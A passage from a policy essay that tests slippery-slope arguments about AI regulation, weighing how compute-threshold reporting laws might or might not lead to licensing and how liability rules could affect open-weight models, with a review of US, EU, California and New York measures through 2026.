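A company just above a compute threshold can complain of unequal treatment, because rivals just below it will have equally capable models. Equal treatment would then mean reporting duties for all of them or for none. This argument can justify extending a reporting duty to more companies, but not turning it into a licensing requirement.

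This process is a bigger threat to open models. Suppose a safety law exempts open-weight developers from monitoring how people use their models, because they can't do so. Closed developers may call the exemption unfair, and if lawmakers agree and remove it, open-weight developers will have a duty they can't meet. The podcast's version of the second chain relied on this process.

A halfway rule can also be too hard to administer. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of dropping the rule that obscene material has no free-speech protection, partly because judges found the test for obscenity so hard to apply. A duty to take reasonable precautions against misuse creates a similar difficulty, since somebody has to decide what was reasonable for each model. Officials may prefer a fixed list of tests and a certificate, and companies may too, because a certificate is useful in court. Administrative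 burden could therefore plausibly lead governments to replace vague safety duties with licensing. This is less plausible for a bare duty to report, which is easy to administer.

Under a liability rule, the same burden might lead lawmakers to create a safe harbour, which protects a developer from lawsuits if it met a set standard. This would help open models only if they could meet the standard. As with the obscenity test, lawmakers could also respond by dropping the rule.

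### Attitudes and small changes

People who lack the time to study a question often treat the law as evidence about it. Someone who knows nothing about peyote except that Congress banned it can reasonably guess that it is dangerous. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic and cites a survey in which support for a policy rose when respondents heard that Congress had already enacted it. He expects the effect to be strongest when the subject is complex, many people have no firm view, and the public trusts the lawmakers.

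Compute thresholds are certainly complex, and few voters have studied them, but it is less certain that voters would trust a law that uses them. A law that voters see as a deal for special interests is likely to change few minds. Vance's "trojan horse" remark encouraged people to see AI regulation that way.

A new law also changes which options look extreme. If the options are no rule, reporting and licensing, licensing is the most extreme. Once reporting is the law, the options may be reporting, licensing and a ban on the largest models, and licensing becomes the compromise. People may also give the first law undeserved credit. If no AI catastrophe follows a reporting law, its supporters will say that it worked, though a catastrophe may have been unlikely anyway. Volokh suggests that opponents of the later step should insist on a sound way to evaluate the first law while legislators are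 still debating it and need their votes.

Judges also take cues from legislation. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether maritime law allowed lawsuits over wrongful deaths. No federal statute settled the question, so Justice Harlan treated the many statutes that allowed such lawsuits in other settings as establishing a general policy. A court hearing an ordinary negligence case against an AI developer might use another state's AI law the same way. Liability for open models could then grow without any further vote by legislators.

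Tolerance of small changes is a simpler mechanism, because nobody has to be persuaded. Voters ignore minor adjustments, and reporters are less interested in the sixth or seventh change than in the first. An agency that revises a technical definition will attract little attention, so a16z's fear of a widening definition is plausible. But licensing is a conspicuous step, and investors and developers are watching for it.

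Courts are more exposed to gradual change. Rizzo and Whitman imagine legal cases on a scale from 1, where some ruling is clearly right, to 0, where it is clearly wrong. Judges treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. After making the ruling at 0.95, they follow precedent and make it again at 0.9, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.1. The mistake is to assume that if one case resembles a second, and the second resembles a third, the first must resemble the third.

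Sympathy can lead judges from one exception to the next. Rizzo and Whitman borrow the philosopher David Hume's idea that general rules of justice sometimes produce harsh results, which a kind-hearted judge will want to avoid. Judges also care about their reputation for following precedent, so only the most compassionate will make the first exception. Each exception then makes the next one easier to defend. A hospital that has lost its computers to an attack would attract more sympathy than the AI company it is suing, and such sympathy seems the most likely reason a negligence rule would drift toward strict liability.

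Vague terms make such drift easier. In *Paternalist Slopes*, Whitman and Rizzo explain that decision-makers save effort by asking whether a new case resembles an old one, and that a clear distinction between cases is the best defence against it. A threshold of 10^26 operations provides that distinction, since a training run is either above or below it, but a term like "reasonable care" does not.

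Judges can't move a sharp line case by case, but people can challenge where the legislature drew it. If the law bars the execution of murderers with an IQ of 70 or below, for example, anyone can ask why the legislature chose 70 and not 69. Similarly, an AI compute threshold moves only when officials or legislators decide to move it, while a standard of care can become stricter without any such decision, as Ng warned.

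### Shifts in political power

A law can also change the makeup of the electorate that votes on the next one. In one of Volokh's examples, half of all voters own guns. Owners oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20% and other voters support it by 75% to 25%, so the ban fails with 47.5% of the vote. The legislature then requires expensive safety training for new buyers. Over time, the share of voters who own guns falls to 40%, and the ban passes with 53%, although neither group has changed its views.

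The same process could affect open models. If liability leads some developers to stop publishing model weights, fewer companies will build products on open models and fewer researchers will depend on them, so a legal ban would meet less resistance. Political power is therefore one of the more plausible mechanisms for the second chain, provided the liability rule is heavy enough to discourage publication.

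If a narrower AI law led to licensing, the main reason would be that licensing had gained new supporters. An agency's staff tend to favour a broader version of the law they enforce, and companies that sell safety tests would profit if every model had to be tested. Large developers that can easily afford a licence might support licensing as a barrier to competitors, like the "Bootleggers" Andreessen describes.

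Legislators can also misjudge a movement's power, because they don't know how many votes it controls and guess from whether it has been winning. A victory on a reporting law would make supporters of AI regulation look stronger when a licensing bill came up. Volokh suggests avoiding this by giving each side something in the same bill. A defeat can also strengthen the losing side, by alarming its supporters and bringing in donations and volunteers.

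Volokh defends opposing a mild proposal because of who supports it. A voter who can't estimate the risk of a slide may reasonably be suspicious when supporters of a small step are known to want a large one. The suspicion had some basis in 2023, when several people who favoured reporting thresholds also favoured licensing or treated it as an option. Volokh treats this suspicion only as a presumption, which a good enough proposal can overcome. Knowing what supporters want also doesn't show that they will get it, since they may lack the votes.

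### Decisions that combine badly

Rizzo and Whitman describe another process, in which different majorities approve two measures separately and produce a combination that almost nobody wanted. In their example, 49% of voters want generous welfare without tighter immigration rules, another 49% want neither, and 2% want both. Generous welfare passes with 51%. The 49% who opposed it now want fewer immigrants to pay for, so they join the 2% who wanted both measures and pass tighter immigration rules, also with 51%. Yet 98% would rather have kept the original policy than end up with both.

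Courts could reach a practical ban on open models in a similar way, and this route requires fewer new decisions than any other. One court might hold that a developer must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable misuse. In an unrelated case, another might find it foreseeable that people will strip the safeguards from an open model, as they had already done for less than $2.50. Together, the two rulings suggest that publishing the weights of a dangerous model is careless, although neither court had to decide that question.

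The equivalent for compute thresholds would start with a reporting law that included a finding that models trained with more than 10^26 operations could cause a catastrophe. If lawmakers separately accepted the principle that nobody should release a potentially catastrophic product without approval, the finding and the principle together would justify licensing. But that principle is broad, and its opponents would see that it led to licensing.

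If any of these mechanisms is operating, it should leave traces:

| Mechanism | From thresholds to licensing | From liability to the loss of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | A licensing bill reuses the reporting law's definitions, staff and filing system | Little to expect |
| Enforcement need | Sponsors of a stricter bill cite developers who evaded the threshold | Sponsors of a ban cite victims who had nobody to sue |
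| Equal treatment | Regulated companies lobby to extend the rule to their rivals | Closed developers lobby against exemptions for open ones |
| Administrative burden | Officials or companies ask for approvals to settle what a vague duty requires | Lawmakers replace case-by-case judgments with a standard that open models can't meet |
| Changed attitudes | Support for licensing rises after a reporting law passes, mainly among people without firm views | Courts cite AI statutes that don't govern the case |
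| Small changes | An agency widens its definitions with little press coverage | Courts impose liability for ever more remote harms, each citing the last ruling |
| Political power | Agency staff, testing firms or large developers lobby for licences | Fewer open developers remain to oppose new restrictions |
| Combined decisions | Lawmakers join a finding of danger to a separate rule about approval | Courts join separate rulings on care and foreseeability |

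A slippery-slope claim is confirmed only if the first step helped bring about the feared one. If a government imposed licensing under an older legal power, without using the reporting law or anything that grew out of it, the prediction would have come true for a different reason.

### A vote among 100 legislators

A worked example shows how many assumptions a slippery-slope argument requires. Of 100 legislators, 40 prefer no rule, 35 prefer a reporting threshold enforced by a new agency, and 25 prefer licensing. The table groups them by how they rank all three options before any law exists.

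| Legislators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | No rule | Reporting | Licensing |
| 12 | No rule | Licensing | Reporting |
| 20 | Reporting | No rule | Licensing |
| 15 | Reporting | Licensing | No rule |
| 25 | Licensing | Reporting | No rule |

The first vote is between licensing and no rule. Licensing loses 40 to 60, with votes only from its own 25 supporters and the 15 who prefer reporting but would accept a licence. The reporting threshold beats no rule 60 to 40, because all 35 of its supporters and the 25 who want licensing vote for it.

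A few years later someone proposes licensing again, this time to replace the threshold. The 15 had preferred reporting because a licensing agency seemed too expensive to create. Now that an agency exists, they switch to licensing. The 12 never wanted any rule, but they think a clear licence is better for business than a vague duty to report whatever an official may later consider important. They vote for licensing too, and it wins 52 to 48.

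The result depends on those 27 votes, 15 of which come from lower costs and 12 from administrative burden. The 12 haven't changed their minds, since they always preferred licensing to reporting, but nobody had asked them to choose between the two. If the new agency is expensive or incompetent and the 15 stay with reporting, licensing gets only 37 votes. If the 12 find the reporting duty clear enough, licensing gets 40. Losing just two of the 27 would leave a tie at 50, and the bill would fail.

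The example also assumes a bare majority is enough. Volokh uses 55% in his examples, because a bill usually has to pass two chambers and get an executive's signature. By that standard, the threshold would still pass with 60 votes, but licensing would fail with 52.

By the same rankings, a motion to repeal licensing and return to no rule would win 60 to 40, since the 20 who like reporting prefer no rule to a licence. The legislature could therefore keep cycling through the same options. The slide ends at licensing only if something blocks repeal, so a slippery-slope argument needs evidence of that too. Rizzo and Whitman point out that reversing a policy is often harder than adopting it. For example, companies that have paid for licences might fight repeal, or party leaders might refuse to hold the vote.

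The 20 legislators who like reporting and like licensing least should worry most. Their votes pass the first step, and without it they would have kept their second choice, no rule. If ten of them foresaw the outcome and voted against the threshold, it would get only 50 votes and fail. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, because a rule that 60 of the 100 legislators prefer to no rule can fail only because some of them fear what it will lead to.

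### The chance without the first step

In symbols, where P(X | Y) means the probability of X if Y happens, the cost that a slope adds to the first step is:

**slope cost = [P(feared step | first step) − P(feared step | no first step)] × harm of the feared step**

Opponents of AI regulation talk almost entirely about the chance that adopting a modest measure will lead to licensing. The chance of licensing if that measure is refused depends on more than how popular licensing is today. Volokh acknowledges that refusing a modest measure can provoke a backlash that brings about the result its opponents fear, though he doesn't analyze this possibility further.

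An accident is the obvious way for this to happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next ten years. With a reporting threshold in place, Congress would respond to the accident by adopting licensing half the time. Without one, it would do so 70% of the time, because it would have no milder law to strengthen and the public would want something drastic. If no accident happens, licensing has a 15% chance with the threshold, thanks to the mechanisms of the slope, and a 5% chance without it. (All these figures are invented.) Then:

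- With the threshold, the chance of licensing is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 15% = 22%.
- Without it, the chance is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%.

The threshold raises the probability of licensing by four percentage points. If licensing would do $50 billion of harm, that increase has an expected cost of $2 billion, and the threshold is still worth adopting if its own net benefits are larger than that.

If the chance of an accident is 40% instead, the chance of licensing is 29% with the reporting law and 31% without it, so someone who hates licensing has a reason to support the law. With these figures, the law makes licensing less likely once the chance of an accident passes one in three, or at a lower chance if the law also prevents some accidents. Two people who agree about every mechanism can therefore disagree about whether the law makes licensing more likely, because only one of them expects an accident.

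Slippery-slope claims are hard to prove even after a second law has passed, because it is so hard to tell whether that law would have passed without the first. Volokh says he would have liked to include case studies but mostly left them out for this reason.

### Objections to slippery-slope reasoning

The most common objection is that we can accept the good rule now and refuse the bad one later. Volokh replies that "we" refers to different people in the two halves of that sentence. In the example of the 100 legislators, the 20 who wanted only reporting still see how it differs from licensing and vote against licensing, but they lose because other legislators have stopped voting with them.

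Whitman and Rizzo borrow the terms *reasonable* and *effective* from the philosopher Bernard Williams to describe distinctions. The distinction between reporting and licensing is reasonable because there is a sensible argument for it, but it is effective only if legislators respect it in practice.

Rizzo and Whitman also answer the objection that if the feared step were foreseeable, the first step would never have looked attractive. They reply that people often overlook distant consequences, and that the purpose of a slippery-slope argument is to point them out. This is a good defence of making the argument, but it doesn't help much when everyone has already heard the argument, as they have in the debate over AI.

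The remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that legislators who want licensing in 2030 may know something their predecessors didn't, so today's preferences shouldn't necessarily come first. Rizzo and Whitman reply that the first step may have created the bad conditions that make the later one seem sensible, and that we can have preferences about which values people come to hold. Volokh concedes more to the objection. He writes that what some people call desensitisation, others call learning, and that a person who isn't sure licensing is bad might want to try the first step and see.

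The concession matters for AI because a reporting law is meant to gather information. If several years of reports showed that companies were releasing dangerous models despite their own test results, support for licensing would rise, with good reason. The reporting law would have caused that change, so this would count as a slippery slope under Volokh's broad definition. But it would be an argument against the reporting law only for someone who would still oppose licensing after reading the reports.

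Slippery-slope arguments can also be made against policies that nearly everyone accepts. Creating a police force, for example, carries some risk of a police state. Volokh agrees that such arguments can't always be decisive. Someone making one has to show that the risk outweighs the first step's benefits.

### The slope test

A slope claim about AI regulation should be able to answer five questions, which together make up the *slope test*.

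1. **What exactly is the feared step?** "Government control of AI" is too vague to check. So are "licensing" and "a ban on open models," unless the speaker says which version is meant. A speaker can't take the likelihood from a narrow version and the harm from a broad one.

2. **Which mechanism leads there?** The speaker should name it and say what people would see if it were operating. A long chain needs a mechanism for every link, and its probability shrinks accordingly. If a chain has three links and each has a 50% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of reaching the end is 12.5%.

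3. **Who must change their mind or gain power?** In the voting example, the answer was 15 legislators who objected to the cost of a new agency and 12 who disliked vague duties. A real claim can rarely be so exact, but it can identify the officials, judges, voters or companies whose behaviour would have to change, and give some reason to expect it. People who wanted the feared step all along don't count, because the first step didn't win them over, unless it gave them power that they previously lacked.

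4. **How likely is the feared step without the first?** The answer has to include accidents, changes of government, and laws that already let officials act. It also has to allow for the chance that refusing the first step will make the feared one more likely.

5. **What could stop the slide?** If a cheap safeguard would do it, the slope is a reason to add the safeguard, not to reject the rule. A reporting law could forbid the agency to require approval before release. A later legislature could repeal such a clause, though Volokh thinks that even a promise with no legal force has some moral and political influence. Constitutional limits are stronger. If courts held that the First Amendment gave some protection to publishing model weights, supporters of open models could accept a modest liability rule with less fear of a ban. Rizzo and Whitman warn that no such barrier is certain to hold, because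 people who can't get around a rule can still argue for changing it.

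## What became of compute thresholds

The slippery slope from compute thresholds to licensing would begin with officials widening the definition of a covered model, other states copying the law, and regulators adding detailed safety standards. These steps should show up in legal texts, and governments wrote and dropped enough thresholds between October 2023 and December 2026 that we can check whether they happened.

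| Rule | Threshold | What it triggered | Who could change the figure | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained on DNA or RNA data | Reports to the federal government | Commerce Department | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission; duty to assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission, by delegated act | In force; amendments in 2026 postponed some deadlines |
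| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 and $100 million | Safety protocol, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | A state agency from 2027 for compute; the legislature for dollars | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (US, January 2025) | 10^26, closed weights only | Export licence | Commerce Department | Abandoned May 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
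| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53, plus registration | Legislature | Signed December 2025, rewritten March 2026, in force from January 2027 |

The main American compute threshold has stayed at 10^26 operations, from President Biden's order to the New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers have changed the duties attached to the threshold, the companies it applies to, and who may revise it.

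### The federal order and the EU Act

The Commerce Department could have adjusted the threshold in Biden's order, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out, but it left the figure at 10^26 for the nearly fifteen months before President Trump revoked the order on taking office. So the first compute threshold never led to a licensing requirement. This is weak evidence against a slippery slope, because fifteen months is a short time for one to develop.

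The EU Act gives officials more discretion. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk," meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on other criteria, such as its number of users. It can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If officials tend to expand their own remit, as a16z feared, one would expect to see it first in Brussels.

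In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would normally count as general-purpose if it could generate language, or images or video from text. This figure marks where the Act's lighter duties begin, such as keeping technical documentation, and did not lower the 10^25 threshold for the heavier ones. The Act already imposed the lighter duties on general-purpose models without giving a number. The Commission's consultation draft had set the figure at 10^22, so it rose tenfold before publication.

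The digital omnibus, the package of amendments that won final approval in June 2026, was mostly about deadlines and paperwork. The Commission's proposal for it did not change the 10^25 compute threshold.

### What SB 1047 let officials change

Before a June 2024 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tried in *SB 1047* (2024) to correct what it saw as misconceptions about the bill. It told legislators that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million to train, and that this threshold "cannot be altered except by future legislative action."

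That was true of the dollar figure but not of the compute figure. The quoted sentence could mislead only someone who read it alone, because the committee said earlier in the same synopsis that its amendments would let the Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. The body of the analysis shows that this meant updating the compute thresholds.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), kept this power and gave it to the state's Government Operations Agency. The bill required the agency to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, to update the thresholds for new and fine-tuned models. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve them. If the agency missed the first deadline, 10^26 would stay in place until it acted. The agency had to consider the latest science,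 similar federal thresholds and the views of industry and the open-source community, but the bill did not limit it to raising the figure. So a16z was right that officials could have widened the definition without a vote in the legislature.

The agency could not have widened the law very far by lowering the compute threshold, because a newly trained model also had to pass the $100 million cost test. The two tests coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar, since 10^26 operations then cost exactly $100 million. If computing costs more than that, some $100 million models use fewer than 10^26 operations, and a lower compute threshold would cover them. If it costs less, every model below 10^26 operations also costs less than $100 million, so the agency could have cut the compute threshold to zero without covering any more models. Computing gets cheaper over time and the dollar threshold rose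 with inflation, so the agency's power to widen the law would have shrunk.

The June version covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, that is $30 million, so the committee's statement that the bill reached only models costing over $100 million was wrong even before 2027. From 2027, the Division could have set the fine-tuning threshold at any level. Andrew Ng's warning that small teams might end up needing auditors was a fair reading of this version. The final text added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million, which removed most of the danger.

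The committee also wrote that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI." But under the version it was analysing, from January 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a covered model. A private auditor accredited by the Division would have issued the certificate. This falls short of a government licence, but the developer would still have needed prior approval from an auditor the state had accepted. Opponents who saw licensing in the bill that summer had a stronger case than the committee admitted.

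The certificate was dropped by the end of the summer. In the final text, an auditor checks the developer's compliance once a year, and the developer sends the attorney general a statement within 30 days after release. The developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it judges that risk itself, and the attorney general has to go to court to challenge its judgment.

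The definition of a covered model also narrowed. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. The final bill covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. The earlier version would have dealt better with efficient models, but developers would have had trouble knowing whether it applied to them.

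Governor Newsom's veto on September 29, 2024 ended the bill. One of his doubts was about the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on cost and computation, or whether the state should evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors." Opponents of the bill welcomed the veto, but this reasoning doesn't obviously lead to less regulation, because a state judging actual risks would have to look at small models too.

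### The AI Diffusion Rule

The best evidence for the slope claim came in the last days of the Biden administration. On January 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that companies would need authorisation to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to a broad set of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the reporting order. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the requirement would have been the first export control on AI model weights.

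In under fifteen months, the federal government went from asking for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations to requiring a licence to export some of them. Anyone who predicted this in October 2023 would have been right. Export licensing is a form of licensing, so a defender of thresholds who says that reporting has never led to licensing has to explain this case.

The rule's licensing requirement covered some model training as well as export. Large data-centre operators could apply for a special status that let them import chips more freely. One condition of that status, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), barred them from training a controlled model outside a list of approved countries without authorisation.

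But the rule's exemptions ran against the fear about software in general. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, even if training the closed model had taken more than 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a better open model. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could move their weights to most places without applying for a licence. The conditions for data centres stated that they did not prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code. A developer could avoid the licence by publishing the model openly, which is close to the opposite of what Togelius predicted.

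The reporting threshold probably made the licence requirement a little easier to write, because it gave the department a ready-made definition of a powerful model, so the department did not have to defend a new one. But it is hard to argue that the threshold made the requirement much more likely. The department's legal authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which predates every compute threshold, and most of the rule was about chips, which the department had been restricting since 2022. The motive was to keep advanced AI away from foreign adversaries, which did not require reports from American developers. The government could have written the same rule, with the same number or a slightly different one, if Biden had never asked anyone to report anything.

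On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. No developer ever needed a licence under it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on companies, the harm to innovation and the damage to relations with dozens of countries. The Bureau promised a replacement.

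This offers little reassurance. The rule fell because the presidency changed hands, and it might well have taken effect if the election had gone the other way. The episode shows that a government can move quickly from a threshold to a licence, and that a new government can reverse the move just as quickly when the licence rests on an agency's regulation. A licence required by statute would be harder to remove.

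### California and New York after the veto

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047 (Governor of California, 2025). The new law kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped almost everything that had made SB 1047 controversial.

A developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model, with basic facts such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet or require anyone to approve a release.

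California gave way completely on the question that worried a16z. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions, once a year from January 2027, and the legislature has to pass them.

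Two details of SB 53, however, support the slippery-slope argument. The law has no minimum training cost, so it counts a cheap model above 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 would not have done. The legislature also included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." That finding strongly hints at further regulation, but it describes what legislators would do if the danger grew, and legislators who never passed SB 53 could reach the same view.

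New York is the best test of Anjney Midha's prediction that a California law would set a precedent for other states. He was right about the copying, but if the worry was that the copies would be stricter, he was wrong about the direction.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The original bill was much tougher than SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly outside audits, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and smaller models made from them by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

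Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 removed the ban on risky deployment, the audits and the distillation clause, and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as copied almost word for word from California's. In this case, a mild first law led to the weakening of a harsher one. Volokh's scheme allows for this, since an existing law can shift attitudes in favour of the compromise it embodies, but opponents of SB 1047 never mentioned the possibility.

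The amendments also added a requirement that looks more like a licence. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees.

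This is registration, because the law gives the regulator no stated power to refuse a statement on the grounds that it objects to the model. A developer files and carries on. But the law is worded like a licensing law, forbidding an activity to anyone who has not filed, and the state will have an office with a budget, a published list of companies and broad power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, though the text gives it no express power to change the 10^26 threshold. If New York ever adopts licensing, it will have much less to build than it would have had in 2024, as the lower-costs mechanism predicts.

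On May 15, 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendments, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill that would require the same office to write minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 2028. No developer had yet filed a report under the existing law. The bill would add one section to that law and reuse all its definitions (New York State Senate, 2026). The office would review the standards every year and tighten or otherwise update them where it found gaps.

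So the chain's prediction about detailed safety standards has some support. The bill went to a Senate committee. Its standards would apply to what a company writes in its framework, and it would not require approval before release. The mild law did not make Gounardes, who proposed the bill, want stricter rules. He had sponsored that law with a ban on unreasonably risky deployment, which he had just lost in the amendments. The slope test therefore depends on whether the mild law won over anyone else or gave him a tool he lacked, and it did give him the office.

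### How a fixed number drifts

A compute threshold can cover more models over time even if regulators never change it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a typical large training run becomes ten times larger in about a year and a half, so a threshold set just above the biggest models soon covers ordinary ones.

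Better algorithms have the opposite effect, allowing capable models to fall below the threshold. The same article cites estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take half as many in nine months and a tenth as many in two and a half years.

These trends mean that no single threshold can both follow the largest models and stay at the same level of ability. Suppose a legislature sets the line at 10^26 and both trends continue for three years:

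- To keep covering only the largest models, the line would have to rise 64- to 125-fold, to somewhere around 10^28.
- To keep covering models of the same ability, it would have to fall sixteenfold, to about 6 × 10^24.

The two answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If legislators leave the threshold unchanged, the law may come to cover more companies and fewer of the models it was written to address.

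Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models the existing thresholds would catch. They projected the total compute that developers would put into training, then divided it among models of different sizes in proportions based on past years. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25, the EU's threshold, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals), with each year adding more models than the one before. They also tested a moving threshold that would catch any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it caught 14 to 16 models a year.

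The forecast depends on developers continuing to use more compute on many models, and by late 2026 that was less certain. Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, most of them are not "frontier models" under California's definition, although some advanced the state of the art, and the law's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to them. This should trouble a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities more than the growing count does.

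Laws differ in what they count as training compute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act add the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so work after the main run can push a model over the threshold. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. Two laws with the same threshold can therefore cover different models, and a legislature or agency could widen a law by changing the counting method without changing the threshold. Counting methods would be a good place to look for the small, unnoticed changes that Volokh describes. So far the change in counting has been made publicly, through statutes.

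This drift supports a fair objection to the first step itself: the legislature should know that a law covering a dozen models may cover a hundred in five years. The drift could become part of a slippery slope if covering more companies led to a larger agency that then pressed for more power. It could equally give a hundred companies a reason to lobby for repeal.

### Whether compute is the right trigger

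The policy writer Dean Ball argued against thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in the spring of 2024. He compared them to American banking law, which regulates banks more heavily as they grow. This distorts banks' behaviour, but they generally want to grow anyway. His main argument was that AI developers already try to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. As an example, he cited an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

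Ball thought this left lawmakers with two bad choices. They could keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, but then the law would cover only the largest companies, which he thought took safety seriously anyway, while smaller ones reached the same abilities soon afterwards. Or they could leave it near 10^26, and much of the industry would eventually come under government oversight. He preferred to apply and amend existing law and to develop voluntary technical standards. He did not predict that thresholds would lead to licensing. He was willing to keep reporting requirements at the frontier, but he opposed making more burdensome rules depend on a compute threshold.

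Replying later that year, Transformer concedes that compute is a crude measure but asks what critics would use instead. Testing models directly for dangerous abilities is better in principle, but someone has to decide which models to test. Testing all of them would make every startup pay for expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly can't help anyone build a weapon. Other possible triggers, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release. A compute threshold spares small developers because they can't afford to cross it. Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer would use the threshold only as a first filter, and any restrictions would depend on test results.

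This is a strong argument for having some filter, but the filter will keep sparing small developers only if someone keeps raising the threshold, and no American legislature has. California and New York protected small companies by adding a revenue threshold, which does not depend on the price of computing. A startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations in 2028 will have to publish a short report on it and disclose serious incidents, but the other requirements will not apply until the company's annual revenue reaches $500 million. Ball's second bad choice has therefore turned out milder than he expected. His point that efficient models can fall below the compute threshold has held up better, and the revenue threshold does not fix that problem.

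California's safeguard against a slippery slope also makes its compute threshold harder to update. The Institute for Law & AI, which published the article on compute thresholds, wants every threshold to come with a mechanism for updating it. SB 1047 had one, and opponents treated it as the first step down the slope. SB 53 leaves the decision to the legislature, which prevents an agency from quietly lowering the threshold but also from quickly raising it once it has become absurdly low.

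### Efforts to override state laws

Opponents' slippery-slope arguments left out political resistance to regulation, but state AI legislation met it in Washington almost from the start. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). According to Mondaq, it directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard." By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pass legislation overriding such laws.

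An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Cooley advised companies that month to keep complying with both state laws until Congress or a court acted. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the order was public, so the threat did not stop her, though it may be one reason New York settled for California's version. The complaint about fifty discordant state laws is harder to make against two states whose laws are nearly identical.

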